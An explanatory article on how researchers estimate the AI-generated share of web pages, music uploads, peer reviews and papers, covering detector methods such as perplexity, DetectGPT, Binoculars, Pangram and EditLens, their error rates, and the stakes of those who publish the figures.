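# Measuring the AI-generated share of text, media and scholarly output

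## What a figure for the AI-generated share counts

In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that writes fluent text on request, and similar programs now produce songs, images and video. The AI-generated share is the fraction of the text, music or research reaching the public that a machine produced. Estimates of this share for web pages, newspapers, scientific papers, peer reviews and songs range from around one percent to more than half.

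Four figures for the web, all from 2026, range from 10% to about 50%. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, published in August, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English-language web pages and on 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, October 2026) gives a figure of 24%. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, published in May by the marketing firm Graphite, reported that AI writes about 50% of new articles. All three studies drew their pages from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive that collects publicly reachable web pages about once a month, so the source of the data does not explain the spread. The four figures are mostly compatible because they measure different things.

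### Language models and detectors

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which, and it writes by adding a likely next word or part of a word at a time. Some kinds of writing are overrepresented in the training text, so models favour certain words and constructions more than people do. Pew Research Center gives the long dash and the phrase pattern "it's not just X, it's Y" as examples.

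A detector is a program that estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote or edited a text. It usually returns a score, and the person running it picks a cut-off. Pew Research Center used a detector whose scores run from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully AI) and counted every page that scored 0.2 or above. A *flag* is a verdict that a text contains AI writing.

Detectors make two kinds of error, each with its own measure. *Sensitivity* is the fraction of texts with AI involvement that the detector flags. The *false-positive rate* is the fraction of purely human texts that it flags by mistake. *Prevalence*, the quantity of interest, is the true fraction of texts with AI involvement, regardless of what the detector flags.

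Prevalence and the flagged fraction differ because detectors miss some AI text and flag some human text. A detector tested by Visokay and colleagues had a sensitivity of 72% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. Among 1,000 English web pages, 100 of them with AI text, a detector with those rates would flag 72 of the AI pages and about 41 of the 900 human ones. That is 113 pages, or 11.3%, against a prevalence of 10%, and more than a third of the flagged pages would be human-written. The two kinds of error nearly cancel here, but only by chance. If 20 of the 1,000 pages had AI text, the same detector would flag nearly 60.

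Nobody can be certain that a person wrote a given web page from 2026, so researchers usually estimate a detector's false-positive rate on text from a *control period*, before capable language models were in public use. Almost any flag on a page from those years must be a mistake. Pew Research Center's detector flagged about 1% of pages collected in 2021 and 2022, and Pew treats these flags as probable errors. To measure sensitivity, the share of AI-generated texts a detector catches, researchers need texts they know a model wrote, which they often get by prompting the model themselves. The result depends on how closely those texts resemble the AI-generated text people actually post.

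### Four choices behind every share

A published share depends on what counts as AI-generated, which unit is counted, what total the count is divided by, and how AI use is established. The four web figures differ on all of these.

| Figure | What counts | Unit | Total | Evidence of AI origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Meaningful signs of AI writing or editing | Web page | All English pages in the July 2026 snapshot | Flags from one detector, uncorrected |
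| 35% | The same | Web page | Pages in that snapshot dated after ChatGPT's release | The same |
| 24% | AI-generated or AI-edited text | Web page with at least 500 characters of main text | All such pages in the August 2026 snapshot, in every language | Flags from two detectors, corrected for both kinds of error |
| 50% | Mostly AI text | Article or listicle of at least 100 words | English articles published in one quarter | Average of three detectors |

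**What counts as AI-generated.** A person can ask a chatbot to write a whole article or only to edit one they wrote, so anyone estimating the AI-generated share has to decide how much AI involvement counts. Visokay and colleagues count any text that a model generated or revised. That would include their own paper, since they disclose using AI tools to edit it for readability. Graphite counts an article only if most of its text is AI-generated, so it would presumably classify the same paper as human-written.

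The record industry trade bodies RIAA and IFPI are campaigning for two labels, "AI-generated" for fully synthetic tracks and "AI-assisted" for tracks that only partly involve AI, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Over half of all new uploads to Deezer are AI*.

It is unclear how much this choice matters for the web figures. *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online*, an Axios news report on Graphite's numbers, cautions that many articles are now mixtures because writers use AI to outline, draft and edit. Yet the detectors in Graphite's study found few mixtures. GPTZero labelled 6.4% of articles as mixed, and Pangram found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. Mixtures may be rarer than people think, or the detectors may be labelling mixed texts as entirely human or entirely AI. Graphite did not test them on AI drafts that a person had reworked.

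**What is counted.** The AI-generated share depends on what is counted, and music gives the clearest case. *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026), an announcement from the French streaming service Deezer, reports that the company receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all deliveries on peak days. A month later, *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reported that of the more than 53,000 people who joined the service in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. The two percentages are almost unrelated, since the second counts a listener with one such track among two thousand the same as a listener who has nothing else. If Deezer counted plays, the AI-generated share would be between 1% and 3%.

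For text, the unit counted is usually the page, the article or the word. Suppose a recipe page has 900 words written by its owner and a 100-word introduction written by a chatbot. A count of pages with any AI text includes the whole page, a count of AI-generated words includes a tenth of it, and a count of mostly-AI articles excludes it.

Pew Research Center's two figures come from the same snapshot and the same detector, but the larger is a share of new pages and the smaller is a share of all existing pages. If 28 of every 100 pages in an archive date from after ChatGPT's release, and 35% of those 28 show signs of AI, that is about 10 pages. The other 72 are too old to involve a chatbot, so the share for the whole archive is about 10%. The share of existing pages changes slowly because it includes two decades of older writing.

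Only 10% to 15% of the pages in each of Pew Research Center's samples carry a publication date in their code, so the 35% applies only to dated pages, which are not a random sample of the web. The studies also define "new" differently. Pew Research Center includes everything since 30 November 2022, while Graphite's latest figure covers the first three months of 2026. Graphite's series stood at about 36% a year after ChatGPT's launch and later levelled off near 50%, so an average over the whole period must be below the figure for the latest quarter. Graphite also counts only articles and listicles, so it excludes shop listings, contact pages and much else that the other two studies include.

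The AI-generated share also depends on which languages are counted. Visokay and colleagues find AI text on 32.8% of English-only pages and 17.0% of pages with no English, so their combined figure of 24% describes neither group.

**How AI origin is established.** All four web figures rely on detectors. Visokay and colleagues describe another method, which Weixin Liang and colleagues applied to scientific writing. It estimates the AI-generated share of a whole collection from shifts in word frequencies, without classifying individual documents. The labels that RIAA and IFPI propose would rely on voluntary disclosure by artists, record labels and distributors. Disclosure needs no detector, but it misses AI use that people choose not to disclose.

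How detector studies handle flagged text also affects their figures, and the figures for the web conflict. Visokay and colleagues' 32.8% and Pew Research Center's 10% both describe English pages from Common Crawl, collected about a month apart. Both projects used the same freely available Pangram detector and counted AI-edited text. The difference in totals therefore cannot explain a gap of more than three to one. Visokay and colleagues fault Pew Research Center for reporting raw flags, which include the detector's mistakes. The criticism is sound, and their own estimate corrects for both missed AI text and false positives. But detector error alone seems unlikely to explain so large a gap. The two projects also set different cut-offs, and Visokay and colleagues dropped pages with little text, which may matter as much.

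### Who publishes the figures

Detector companies have the most direct stake in these figures, because they sell detection tools. A study that reports a high AI share and a low error rate is good advertising, because it makes detection look both necessary and reliable. When Graphite's study came out, Copyleaks (2026) presented itself in a press release as a core partner in the work, and GPTZero reproduced the findings on its site. Graphite had thanked both companies, along with Pangram, for letting it use their detectors.

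All four web figures rely on Pangram's technology, so a systematic fault in its models would affect all of them. Pew Research Center and Visokay and colleagues used Pangram's open model, and Graphite used its commercial model as one of three detectors. Visokay and colleagues added a second detector that works on a different principle, but they report that Pangram's provides most of the information. They also disclose that Pangram gave them free credits, and state that it neither directed their research decisions nor reviewed their materials before release.

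Graphite, which calls itself a growth agency, helps companies attract visitors through search engines and chatbots. Stat Significant's *How Much of the Internet Is AI Slop?*, an essay in a data newsletter, objects that Graphite advertises itself as an AI-powered search marketing agency and so benefits from a bleak picture of the web. That is a reason to check the study, and Graphite has made checking easier than many firms would by publishing its error tests and the classification of each article, though not the web addresses. Graphite also found that the AI share stopped growing in early 2025, which would be an odd finding for a firm trying to cause alarm.

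Deezer has an interest in these counts because it licenses its detector to the rest of the music industry and markets itself as the service that protects human artists. The counts come from its own system, so outsiders cannot easily repeat them. Deezer set the 57% figure beside a survey by the polling company Ipsos, in which 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. Its chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, cited the gap as a reason to keep raising listeners' awareness.

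Academics and independent polling institutes have less money at stake. Pew Research Center, for example, sells neither detection nor marketing. But both groups can gain attention, and a large, rising share attracts more of it than a small, flat one. University researchers also depend on detector companies for cheap access to the best tools, as the free credits from Pangram show. However, academics and polling institutes tend to publish enough about their methods for rivals to find fault with them, as Visokay and colleagues did with Pew's.

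Some readers take a rising share as a sign that people are losing their influence over culture. In an essay on Binghamton University's site, a scholar responded to an earlier Graphite figure of more than 50% by asking whether it was only a matter of time before human writing became obsolete. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could gradually lose their hold on the economy, culture and the state, gives an argument for this worry. It argues that ideas and works have so far needed people in order to spread, and that AI could take over that role. One measure it suggests is the proportion of widely consumed content created by humans rather than AI.

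## Degrees of machine involvement in a text

Measuring how much widely consumed content people create requires classifying each item as human or AI. Much current writing is hard to classify because a person and a language model both worked on it, and the model's contribution can range from a corrected comma to the whole text.

### From spelling correction to a bare prompt

At the low end of the scale, a program corrects spelling and grammar but otherwise leaves the sentences unchanged. A model that polishes a text rewords sentences for clarity and flow and should keep their meaning. A model can also expand a person's notes into paragraphs. At the high end, someone types a one-line request and publishes the output unedited.

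Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026), in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, built a five-level version of this scale to test detectors on peer reviews of scientific papers. They found that the levels are hard to keep separate, because the model could add points the reviewer had never made if the polishing prompt did not tell it to preserve the content or if the user also uploaded the paper under review.

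Most requests for help with writing fall in the middle of the scale. In an OpenAI study of more than a million ChatGPT conversations, Chatterji and colleagues (2025) found that about two-thirds of writing messages ask ChatGPT to modify text the user supplied, for example by editing, critiquing or translating it. The rest ask for new text.

A yes-or-no count must classify that two-thirds as either AI or not AI. Suppose 300 people each publish one text with ChatGPT's help, and their requests follow the same proportions. A count of texts with any AI involvement would include up to 300 of them, and a count of AI-generated texts would include 100. Real publishing will not match these proportions exactly, because one writer may send ten messages about a single draft, and a critique may leave no machine wording in the text. Website owners can also use software to request thousands of pages from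 a model without opening ChatGPT, which would raise the share of generated text on the web.

### Words, ideas and responsibility

The label "AI-generated" conflates three questions: who chose the words, who supplied the ideas, and who approved the result and is responsible for it. Before language models, one person often did all three, as when a newspaper columnist thought of an argument, worded it and signed it.

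Detectors only provide evidence about the words, but many institutions care more about the other two questions. *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia, 2026) compares the rules of large machine-learning conferences. ICLR's 2026 rules require authors to declare any use of a language model and hold them responsible for whatever it contributes. NeurIPS does not require authors to disclose help with spelling, grammar or editing.

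Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia argue that a detector can be more likely to flag a reviewer who follows the rules on AI use than one who breaks them. Most of the rules allow reviewers to write their own review and have a model fix the grammar, but forbid them to upload a confidential paper to a public chatbot. A reviewer who uploads the paper and then writes the whole review unaided has broken the rules, but a detector would be less likely to flag that review than the grammar-corrected one.

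The three questions come apart in several common cases.

| Case | Who chose the words | Who supplied the ideas | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictated text tidied by a model | Mostly the speaker | The speaker | The speaker |
| Author's own text translated by a model | The model | The author | The author |
| Ten human points expanded to 700 words | Mostly the model | The person, perhaps with additions from the model | The person |
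| Poem picked from twenty machine drafts | The model | Mostly the model | The person who picked it |
| Automated weather report | A template or a model | Instruments and forecasting software | The weather service |
| Text by someone who has picked up a model's style | The person | The person | The person |

When someone dictates a text and a model tidies it, nearly everyone would call the speaker the author. But tidying can range from deleting every "um" to rewriting ten minutes of rambling as clean paragraphs, and in the second case much of the wording is the model's.

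A machine-translated text keeps the author's argument and examples, though a model generated almost every word. Whether to count it as AI-generated depends on the study's purpose. It should be included in a study of how prose on the web is changing, but not in one of whose thinking people read.

In an experiment close to the case of the ten points, Saha and colleagues had models expand the key points of human reviews from an average of 163 words to 679. They consider such reviews mixed but scored them as violations of polishing-only rules because the prompt told the model to elaborate. The person supplied all the ideas if the model only padded the points, but not if it added reasons and examples, and a reader of the finished text cannot easily tell which happened.

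A poem that a person picked from twenty machine drafts is harder to classify. A photographer who takes twenty frames and prints one also makes a choice, but she pointed the camera as well. Picking the best draft is still a contribution, and it matters for human influence over culture, which depends on choosing works as well as making them. But the choice leaves no trace in the wording, so a detector would give the poem the same score if it had been published unread.

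Long before ChatGPT, weather services used software that inserted forecast numbers into stock sentences. Neither a person nor a language model writes each report, so the text is automated but not AI-generated. Detectors may still flag it. Visokay and colleagues found that false positives on web pages from before 2022 cluster on particular sites, and they suspect that site templates trigger the detector.

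In the last case, a person writes without AI but has picked up its style. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, divide definitions of AI-generated text into two families. Some are based on whether a person produced the passage, and others on whether it resembles human writing in a reference collection. This person's text counts as human under the first kind of definition but might not under the second. Detectors can only measure resemblance. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appears 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, so a writer who picks up a few such habits probably becomes easier to flag.

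### How detectors treat polished text

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested how detectors respond to small amounts of AI editing. They had five models polish 300 texts that people had written before language models came into wide use. Some prompts asked for "extremely minor", "minor", "slightly major" or "major" changes. Others asked the model to change a fixed percentage of the words, from 1% to 75%. They dropped versions whose meaning had drifted too far from the original, which left about 14,700 texts, and ran twelve detectors on them.

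Light polishing by AI sharply raised the share of human texts that detectors flagged as AI-generated. GLTR, an older detector, flagged 7% of the untouched texts and 41% of those with extremely minor changes by GPT-4o. After extremely minor changes by Llama 2, a small model from 2023, three commercial detectors flagged 32% (ZeroGPT), 43% (Pangram) and 65% (GPTZero) of the texts.

Detectors often flagged heavily polished texts at about the same rate as lightly polished ones. One detector based on the language model RoBERTa flagged 48% of texts with minor changes and 52% of texts with major ones. Fast-DetectGPT flagged 10.1% of the texts when the polishing model was told to change 1% of the words, and 9.6% when it was told to change 75%.

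Saha and Feizi treat flags on lightly polished texts as false positives, which is right if the aim is to count AI-generated text. If the aim is to count any AI involvement, those flags are correct, and the detectors err by missing most of the other polished texts. Under either definition, a flag from these detectors indicates little about how much editing took place.

The labels also describe the edits the researchers requested, and the models may have changed more than they were asked to. The meaning filter removed 456 of Llama 2's 1,200 versions in the "minor" to "major" set, but only 48 of GPT-4o's. Llama 2 evidently strayed further from its instructions, which may partly explain why detectors flagged its text so often. Saha and Feizi suggest instead that newer models write more like people.

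### How EditLens scores editing

EditLens, a detector from the company Pangram Labs, estimates how heavily a model edited a text on a scale from 0 to 1. Thai, Emi and colleagues (*EditLens*, 2025) trained it in three steps.

1. They collected human texts from before language models were in wide use and had three commercial models edit them, using a pool of 303 instructions that ranged from proofreading to complete rewriting. The models also wrote new texts to match the human ones.

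2. They measured how far each edited text had moved from its original. A separate model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar texts get similar lists. The cosine distance *d* between two embeddings is 0 for identical texts and grows as they diverge. Thai and colleagues converted it into a score *s*:

   - *s* = 0 if *d* is 0.03 or less
   - *s* = (*d* − 0.03) / 0.12 if *d* is between 0.03 and 0.15
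   - *s* = 1 if *d* is 0.15 or more

A distance of 0.09 therefore gives a score of 0.5. They chose 0.03 by inspecting edits, such as one added comma, that were slight enough to leave the text entirely human. They chose 0.15 because it best separated heavily edited texts from AI-generated ones.

3. They trained a language model to predict *s* from the edited text alone. This step is what makes the tool usable, because nobody counting web pages has the author's first draft.

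Thai and colleagues checked the distance measure against human judgment by asking three people which text in each of 100 pairs of edited texts contained more AI editing. Agreement between the people and the measure was 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Cut-offs turn the score into classes. For one version of EditLens, Thai and colleagues set a cut-off of 0.039 to separate human text from text with any AI involvement, and one of 0.960 to separate AI-generated text from everything else. A text that scores 0.5 therefore counts as AI text under the first cut-off but not the second. Using two cut-offs at once gives three classes (human, AI-edited and AI-generated), and EditLens classified 90% of its test texts correctly.

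The cut-offs depend on the version. For a smaller version built on the Llama model, *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint* treats scores below 0.16 as human, 0.16 to 0.63 as AI-edited and anything higher as AI-generated. If Pew Research Center uses this scale, its cut-off of 0.2 falls just inside the AI-edited range.

EditLens tracks the amount of editing better than older detectors. On Saha and Feizi's polished texts, its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the amount of changed text, compared with 0.62 for Pangram's earlier detector, which gave nearly every text a score close to 0 or 1.

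The same tests cast some doubt on Graphite's finding that few web articles are mixtures. Thai and colleagues measured detectors with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector finds most true cases and most of its flags are right. GPTZero had an F1 of 0.90 on AI-generated text but 0.51 on AI-edited text, which makes it more likely that Graphite's detectors missed mixtures. However, Pangram Labs, which sells a rival product, ran the comparison on its own test set.

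A single score still doesn't distinguish heavy edits to a small part of a text from light edits to most of it. *MixDetect* (2026) splits the amount of editing into scope, meaning how much of the text a model touched, and intensity, meaning how heavily it changed those parts. The overall amount is the product of the two. For example, a text scores 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 if a model completely rewrites a fifth of its words, and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 if a model lightly edits four-fifths of them.

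The score measures change in the text and does not directly measure change in its ideas. Thai and colleagues applied nine standard instructions in Grammarly, a writing assistant, to 197 human-written texts. "Fix any mistakes" gave the lowest scores. "Summarize this" and "Make it more detailed" gave the highest, even though a faithful summary contains only the author's ideas, while added detail often comes from the model.

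People also edit machine drafts, which lowers the score. It fell by 0.33 on average after expert editors reworked AI-generated texts. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) describes an experiment by Baumler and colleagues in which 81 people edited model drafts. The edits moved the drafts towards each person's own style, but the edited drafts stayed closer to the model's writing than to what the same person wrote unaided.

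### Texts with a recorded history

All these tests are limited because researchers mostly produced the mixed texts by giving a model a finished draft and a single instruction, while people who write with a chatbot go back and forth with it. Dycke and colleagues built a corpus called AITDNA to capture this process. They had 99 people write short essays and scientific texts in an editor where they could ask a model to continue the text or revise a passage. The editor logged every insertion, deletion, prompt and reply, so the researchers know which words came from the person, which from the model, and which from both.

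The final dataset contains 362 texts, 95 of them written by people without AI. On average, the texts are about 460 words long and switch between human and machine wording 23 times, roughly once every 20 words. Labelling whole paragraphs as human or AI would not work on such texts.

Even with a full record, someone has to decide how much machine wording makes a text count as AI-generated. Dycke and colleagues varied the minimum from 10% to 50% of the words and rescored the same simple detector on the same texts each time. Its F1 changed by 0.07 on AITDNA and by as much as 0.8 on another collection.

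Detectors that judge wording cannot reliably tell whether a person asked a model to polish a text or to do more. In one study, Pangram's commercial detector had an F1 of 0.85 at finding sentences that came mostly from a model. When only sentences from requests that went beyond polishing counted, its F1 fell to 0.25, and it flagged 60% of the sentences it should have passed.

Visokay and colleagues compared the two detectors behind their web estimate on 353 of the AITDNA texts. Of these, 258 are co-written, and in the median co-written text a model produced 77% of the words. Open Pangram, a version of EditLens, flagged 94.2% of the co-written texts. Binoculars-Falcon, which measures how predictable a text is to a pair of language models, flagged 34.1%. On a separate benchmark of wholly AI-generated English text, the two detectors detected almost the same share, 72.0% and 72.7%.

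The gap comes from 258 texts by recruited writers. The model wrote most of the wording, so the gap does not show how the detectors would treat lightly polished text. But it is large enough to change a published share. In a sample of 1,000 web pages, with 100 AI-generated and 100 co-written like the AITDNA texts, Open Pangram would flag about 166 pages and Binoculars-Falcon about 107, ignoring mistaken flags on the rest. Without the co-written pages, they would flag about 72 and 73.

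## How detectors tell machine text from human text

Open Pangram and Binoculars-Falcon disagree about co-written text partly because they are different kinds of detector. Binoculars is *zero-shot*, meaning that it was built without examples of AI text. It relies on the probabilities that ordinary language models give to each word. Pangram is a classifier, a neural network trained on a large number of texts labelled as human or AI to predict the label.

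### Perplexity

A language model can also calculate the probability it would have assigned to each word in a finished text. If most of those probabilities are high, the text resembles what the model would write.

*Perplexity* condenses the probabilities into one number. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, use its logarithm:

log PPL = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_L) / L

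Here L is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the text, and each p is the probability of one token given the tokens before it. Predictable text has a low value. The example below uses invented probabilities for two versions of a sentence that starts with "the".

| Word | Probability in "the kettle began to boil" | Probability in "the kettle began to sulk" |
|---|---|---|
| kettle | 0.1 | 0.1 |
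| began | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| to | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| boil / sulk | 0.5 | 0.001 |
| Log-perplexity | 1.18 | 2.73 |

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and a single odd word can more than double it. People choose odd words more often than models do, so human text tends to have higher perplexity, and the simplest detectors flag any text whose perplexity is below a cut-off. The original GPTZero combined perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much perplexity varies over the course of a text (Emi and Spero, 2024, *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*).

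A cut-off on perplexity misclassifies both machine and human text. Hans and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. The reply had a log-perplexity of 2.20, above the average for human text, because "capybara" and "astrophysicist" rarely occur together. The combination is unsurprising given the prompt, but a detector never has access to the prompt. The Declaration of Independence, though written by humans, has a low perplexity because it appears many times in models' training data.

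### The curvature test

Mitchell, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *DetectGPT*, proposed checking whether small changes make a text less probable. A model's own output already consists of words it rates as likely, so rewording a few of them usually lowers the probability. A person's wording has no such special position, and a change can move the probability either way. The test has four steps:

1. A second model blanks out random two-word stretches until 15% of the words are gone, then fills the gaps with words of its own. Repeating this 100 times gives 100 slightly different versions.
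2. The model suspected of writing the text computes the log probability of the original and of every version.
3. The detector subtracts the versions' average from the original's value.
4. It divides the result by the standard deviation of the versions' values and flags the text if the answer exceeds a cut-off.

Suppose the original has a log probability of −200, and its versions average −212 with a standard deviation of 4. The score is 12 / 4 = 3, which suggests that a machine wrote it. A human passage with a log probability of −260, whose versions average −259 with the same standard deviation, scores −0.25. The name "curvature" comes from calculus, where a function has negative curvature at a point if it falls away in every direction, as at a hilltop. Mitchell and colleagues show that the drop in step 3 approximates the curvature around the text.

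The DetectGPT paper tested its method on 500 human-written news articles and on articles that five models wrote from the same opening words. It measured AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. DetectGPT averaged 0.97, against 0.87 for the best earlier zero-shot method. On passages from a question-answering dataset, its AUROC fell from 0.99 for GPT-2, the smallest of the models, to 0.79 for the largest.

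Step 2 is a serious obstacle for anyone counting AI-generated web pages, because they don't know which model might have written a page and often couldn't get its probabilities if they did. ChatGPT did not provide them when Mitchell and colleagues wrote their paper. Smaller open models can be used instead, with some loss of accuracy. Scoring 100 rewrites of every page is also slow. *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023) makes the comparison faster by using alternatives to each word instead of rewriting whole passages.

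### The Binoculars ratio

Binoculars deals with the capybara by asking how surprising the text is compared with what a machine would have written at the same points. It runs two closely related models over the text and computes

B = log PPL / log X-PPL

The numerator is the text's log-perplexity under one model. The denominator, the cross-perplexity, measures how unlikely the other model's predictions are under that first model, averaged over the text. An unusual topic raises both. A human author's word choices tend to raise the numerator further, since two similar models differ less from each other than either does from a person.

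The capybara text scored 0.73. Its log-perplexity was 2.20, which implies a baseline of about 3.0, so the text was much less surprising than expected in such a strange context. Hans and colleagues flag anything scoring under 0.901 as machine-generated, and human text averages about 1.

The ratio still misclassifies some famous human-written texts. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and 3 of the 11 well-known texts that Hans and colleagues tried were classified as machine-written. This happens because the score measures how likely it is that a similar model could have produced the text, and a model can reproduce the Constitution.

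Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT's texts while flagging only 0.01% of human ones. They tested it on news, creative writing and student essays, and it has done worse on other material. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) note that its miss rate on one dataset rises from 4% to 20% when texts shrink from 256 tokens to 128. Shorter texts give the detector fewer words to average over.

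### Classifiers trained on pairs

A classifier learns whatever distinguishes the human examples from the AI examples in its training data, even if that is unrelated to authorship. If the human examples were restaurant reviews and the AI examples were essays on climate policy, it could score perfectly by detecting words about food. Having a language model write restaurant reviews too would only partly solve this, because its reviews would still tend to differ from the human ones in topic and length.

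Emi and Spero, who founded Pangram Labs, paired each human text with a machine-written counterpart, which they call a mirror. To mirror a three-star restaurant review, they ask a model for a three-star review of the same restaurant at about the same length. For a student essay, they have a model suggest a title and then write an essay under it. Some prompts also include the opening sentences of the human text so that the model continues in the same style. They tell the model to leave out titles and phrases like "Sure, here is an essay", since the classifier would otherwise learn to rely almost entirely on those. With subject, length and format matched, the remaining difference is mostly in how the model writes.

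Adding more pairs stopped helping at about 40,000 examples per type of text, because most examples were too easy to teach the network anything. Emi and Spero then ran the partly trained classifier on about 28 million human documents, nearly all its candidates for training, and collected the ones it wrongly flagged. They generated mirrors of those documents, added both to the training set, and repeated the process until it brought no improvement. By their own figures, the average false-positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02%, and the rate for Wikipedia articles fell from 5.34% to 0.05%.

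Those rates come from held-out documents in the same collections as the training data, which favours the detector. A version trained without any email wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from the energy company Enron, so unfamiliar kinds of writing produced many more errors. GPTZero has also moved away from its perplexity method. Saha and colleagues describe both commercial products as classifiers trained on human texts and their AI mirrors.

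Classifiers can become outdated because they learn patterns in the text of particular models. OpenAI withdrew its own classifier in 2023 because of its low accuracy. Emi and Spero report that Pangram detected over 99.6% of text from seven open models it had not been trained on, but these models dated from about the same time as those in its training data. He and Govindan found that cheap open detectors, including the zero-shot method Binoculars, fail to identify text from the newest models, although zero-shot methods are supposed to be less vulnerable to this problem. A commercial detector would have identified that text, but at more than 300 times the cost.

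### Tests by outsiders

The most widely used public benchmark for detectors is RAID, published by Dugan and colleagues in 2024. It contains more than six million texts generated by eleven models, along with human-written abstracts, news articles, Reddit posts and other writing. Visokay and colleagues tested their candidate detectors on RAID, and two other projects tested detectors on their own material.

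| Test | Detector | AI text detected | Human text wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAID, by Visokay and colleagues | Open Pangram | 72.0% | Cut-off set for 1% on other text |
| The same | Binoculars-Falcon | 72.7% | The same |
| Peer reviews, by Saha and colleagues | Pangram | 98.3% | 0% |
| The same | GPTZero | 95.8% | 1% |
| The same | Fast-DetectGPT | 70% | 0.2% |
| 200 human and 200 AI texts, by *Synthetic Sources* | Pangram and GPTZero | 100% | 0% |

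The commercial detectors did clearly better than the free ones. Visokay and colleagues also tested Pangram's paid model, Pangram 4, on RAID. It missed 36% of the texts that the open model missed and 4% of the texts that the open model caught, for an overall detection rate of about 87%.

The perfect scores don't prove that any detector has a false-positive rate of zero. *Synthetic Sources* (2026), a study of the pages that AI search engines cite, tested detectors on 200 human texts from RAID and on AI texts written by newer models. A detector that makes no errors on 200 human texts could still have a false-positive rate of up to about 1.5%. Saha and colleagues warn that their human reviews, which come from a public dataset, may have been in the commercial detectors' training data.

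Jabarian and Imas (2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source detector across genres, text lengths and models. They found that Pangram performed best, with false positive and false negative rates near zero, and that it remained accurate on passages of 50 words or fewer.

The two leading detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, agree less often on real articles than these tests would suggest. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) ran GPTZero on 500 news articles that Pangram had labelled AI and 500 that it had labelled human. The two detectors agreed on 88.2% of the articles. Only Pangram flagged 108 of the 118 they disagreed on, so GPTZero labelled more than a fifth of Pangram's AI articles as human. Nobody knows which detector was right about the disputed articles. Some of the disagreement may come from articles that mix human and machine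 wording.

A detector's false-positive rate also depends on which labels count as a positive. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested GPTZero and Pangram on application essays written before ChatGPT. Both had very low false-positive rates when only the label "AI" counted. When "mixed" counted as well, Pangram's rate was much higher, and GPTZero's rose tenfold once the researchers also accepted less confident verdicts. The chance of a false flag also grows with the number of essays. At an error rate of 0.5% per essay, an honest applicant who submits four has about a 2% chance of at least one flag.

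*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that no scientific abstracts from 2013 to 2015 were flagged, but after a light AI edit, Pangram flagged 64% of them and GPTZero 38%. Rewording text to avoid detection also lowers sensitivity, by an amount that varies between detectors.

A detector accurate enough to judge one document may still be too inaccurate to measure a rare practice. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 reports by financial analysts from 2023 and 2024 and flagged 105 of them, or 0.3%, as containing AI text. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.3% would flag about that many even if none of the reports contained AI text.

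Some people can also recognize machine text without software, although early studies found that readers did only slightly better than chance. Russell and colleagues (2025), in a paper on how well regular ChatGPT users can spot machine-written articles, hired people to label 300 non-fiction articles as human or AI and explain their decisions. The majority vote of five people who often used language models for writing was wrong on only one article. These readers had no access to any model's probabilities, so their accuracy is good evidence that detectors pick up real features of the prose. Human readers don't help much with measuring the AI-generated share of the web, because they can't label millions of pages.

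### Writers of English as a second language

In 2023 Liang and colleagues ran several commercial detectors on 91 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. According to Hans and colleagues, the detectors wrongly flagged between 48% and 76% of them as machine-written. The likely cause is the essays' low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in common patterns, and a language model assigns high probabilities to those.

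The finding is still a standard objection to detectors, but tests of newer detectors have not reproduced it. Emi and Spero report that an updated GPTZero flagged 7.7% of the same 91 essays, or 1.1% if its "possible AI" label counts as human. Pangram flagged none of those essays and none of 3,907 others by school pupils learning English. It flagged 0.09% of 5,600 essays by Asian undergraduates (about five essays). Pangram's training data included 165,000 texts by learners of English, though not the 91 essays.

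Training on learners' writing cannot be the whole explanation, because Binoculars was not trained on any. Hans and colleagues tested it on essays from a website where learners ask for feedback, both as posted and with the grammar corrected. It classified 99.67% of the essays correctly in each case.

Both results come from the detectors' own developers, so an outside test would be stronger evidence. Both also concern English. Visokay and colleagues measured sensitivity to AI-generated text in other languages at 15.1% for Binoculars-Falcon, 36.3% for Open Pangram and 70.8% for Pangram 4. Current detectors are more likely to miss machine text in other languages than to mistake non-native speakers' English for machine text.

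### The limit on any detector

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023) relate the best performance any detector could achieve to the *total variation distance* (TV) between human and machine writing. TV is the largest difference, across all possible categories of text, between the probability that a machine text falls in a category and the probability that a human text does. It is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if no text could come from both.

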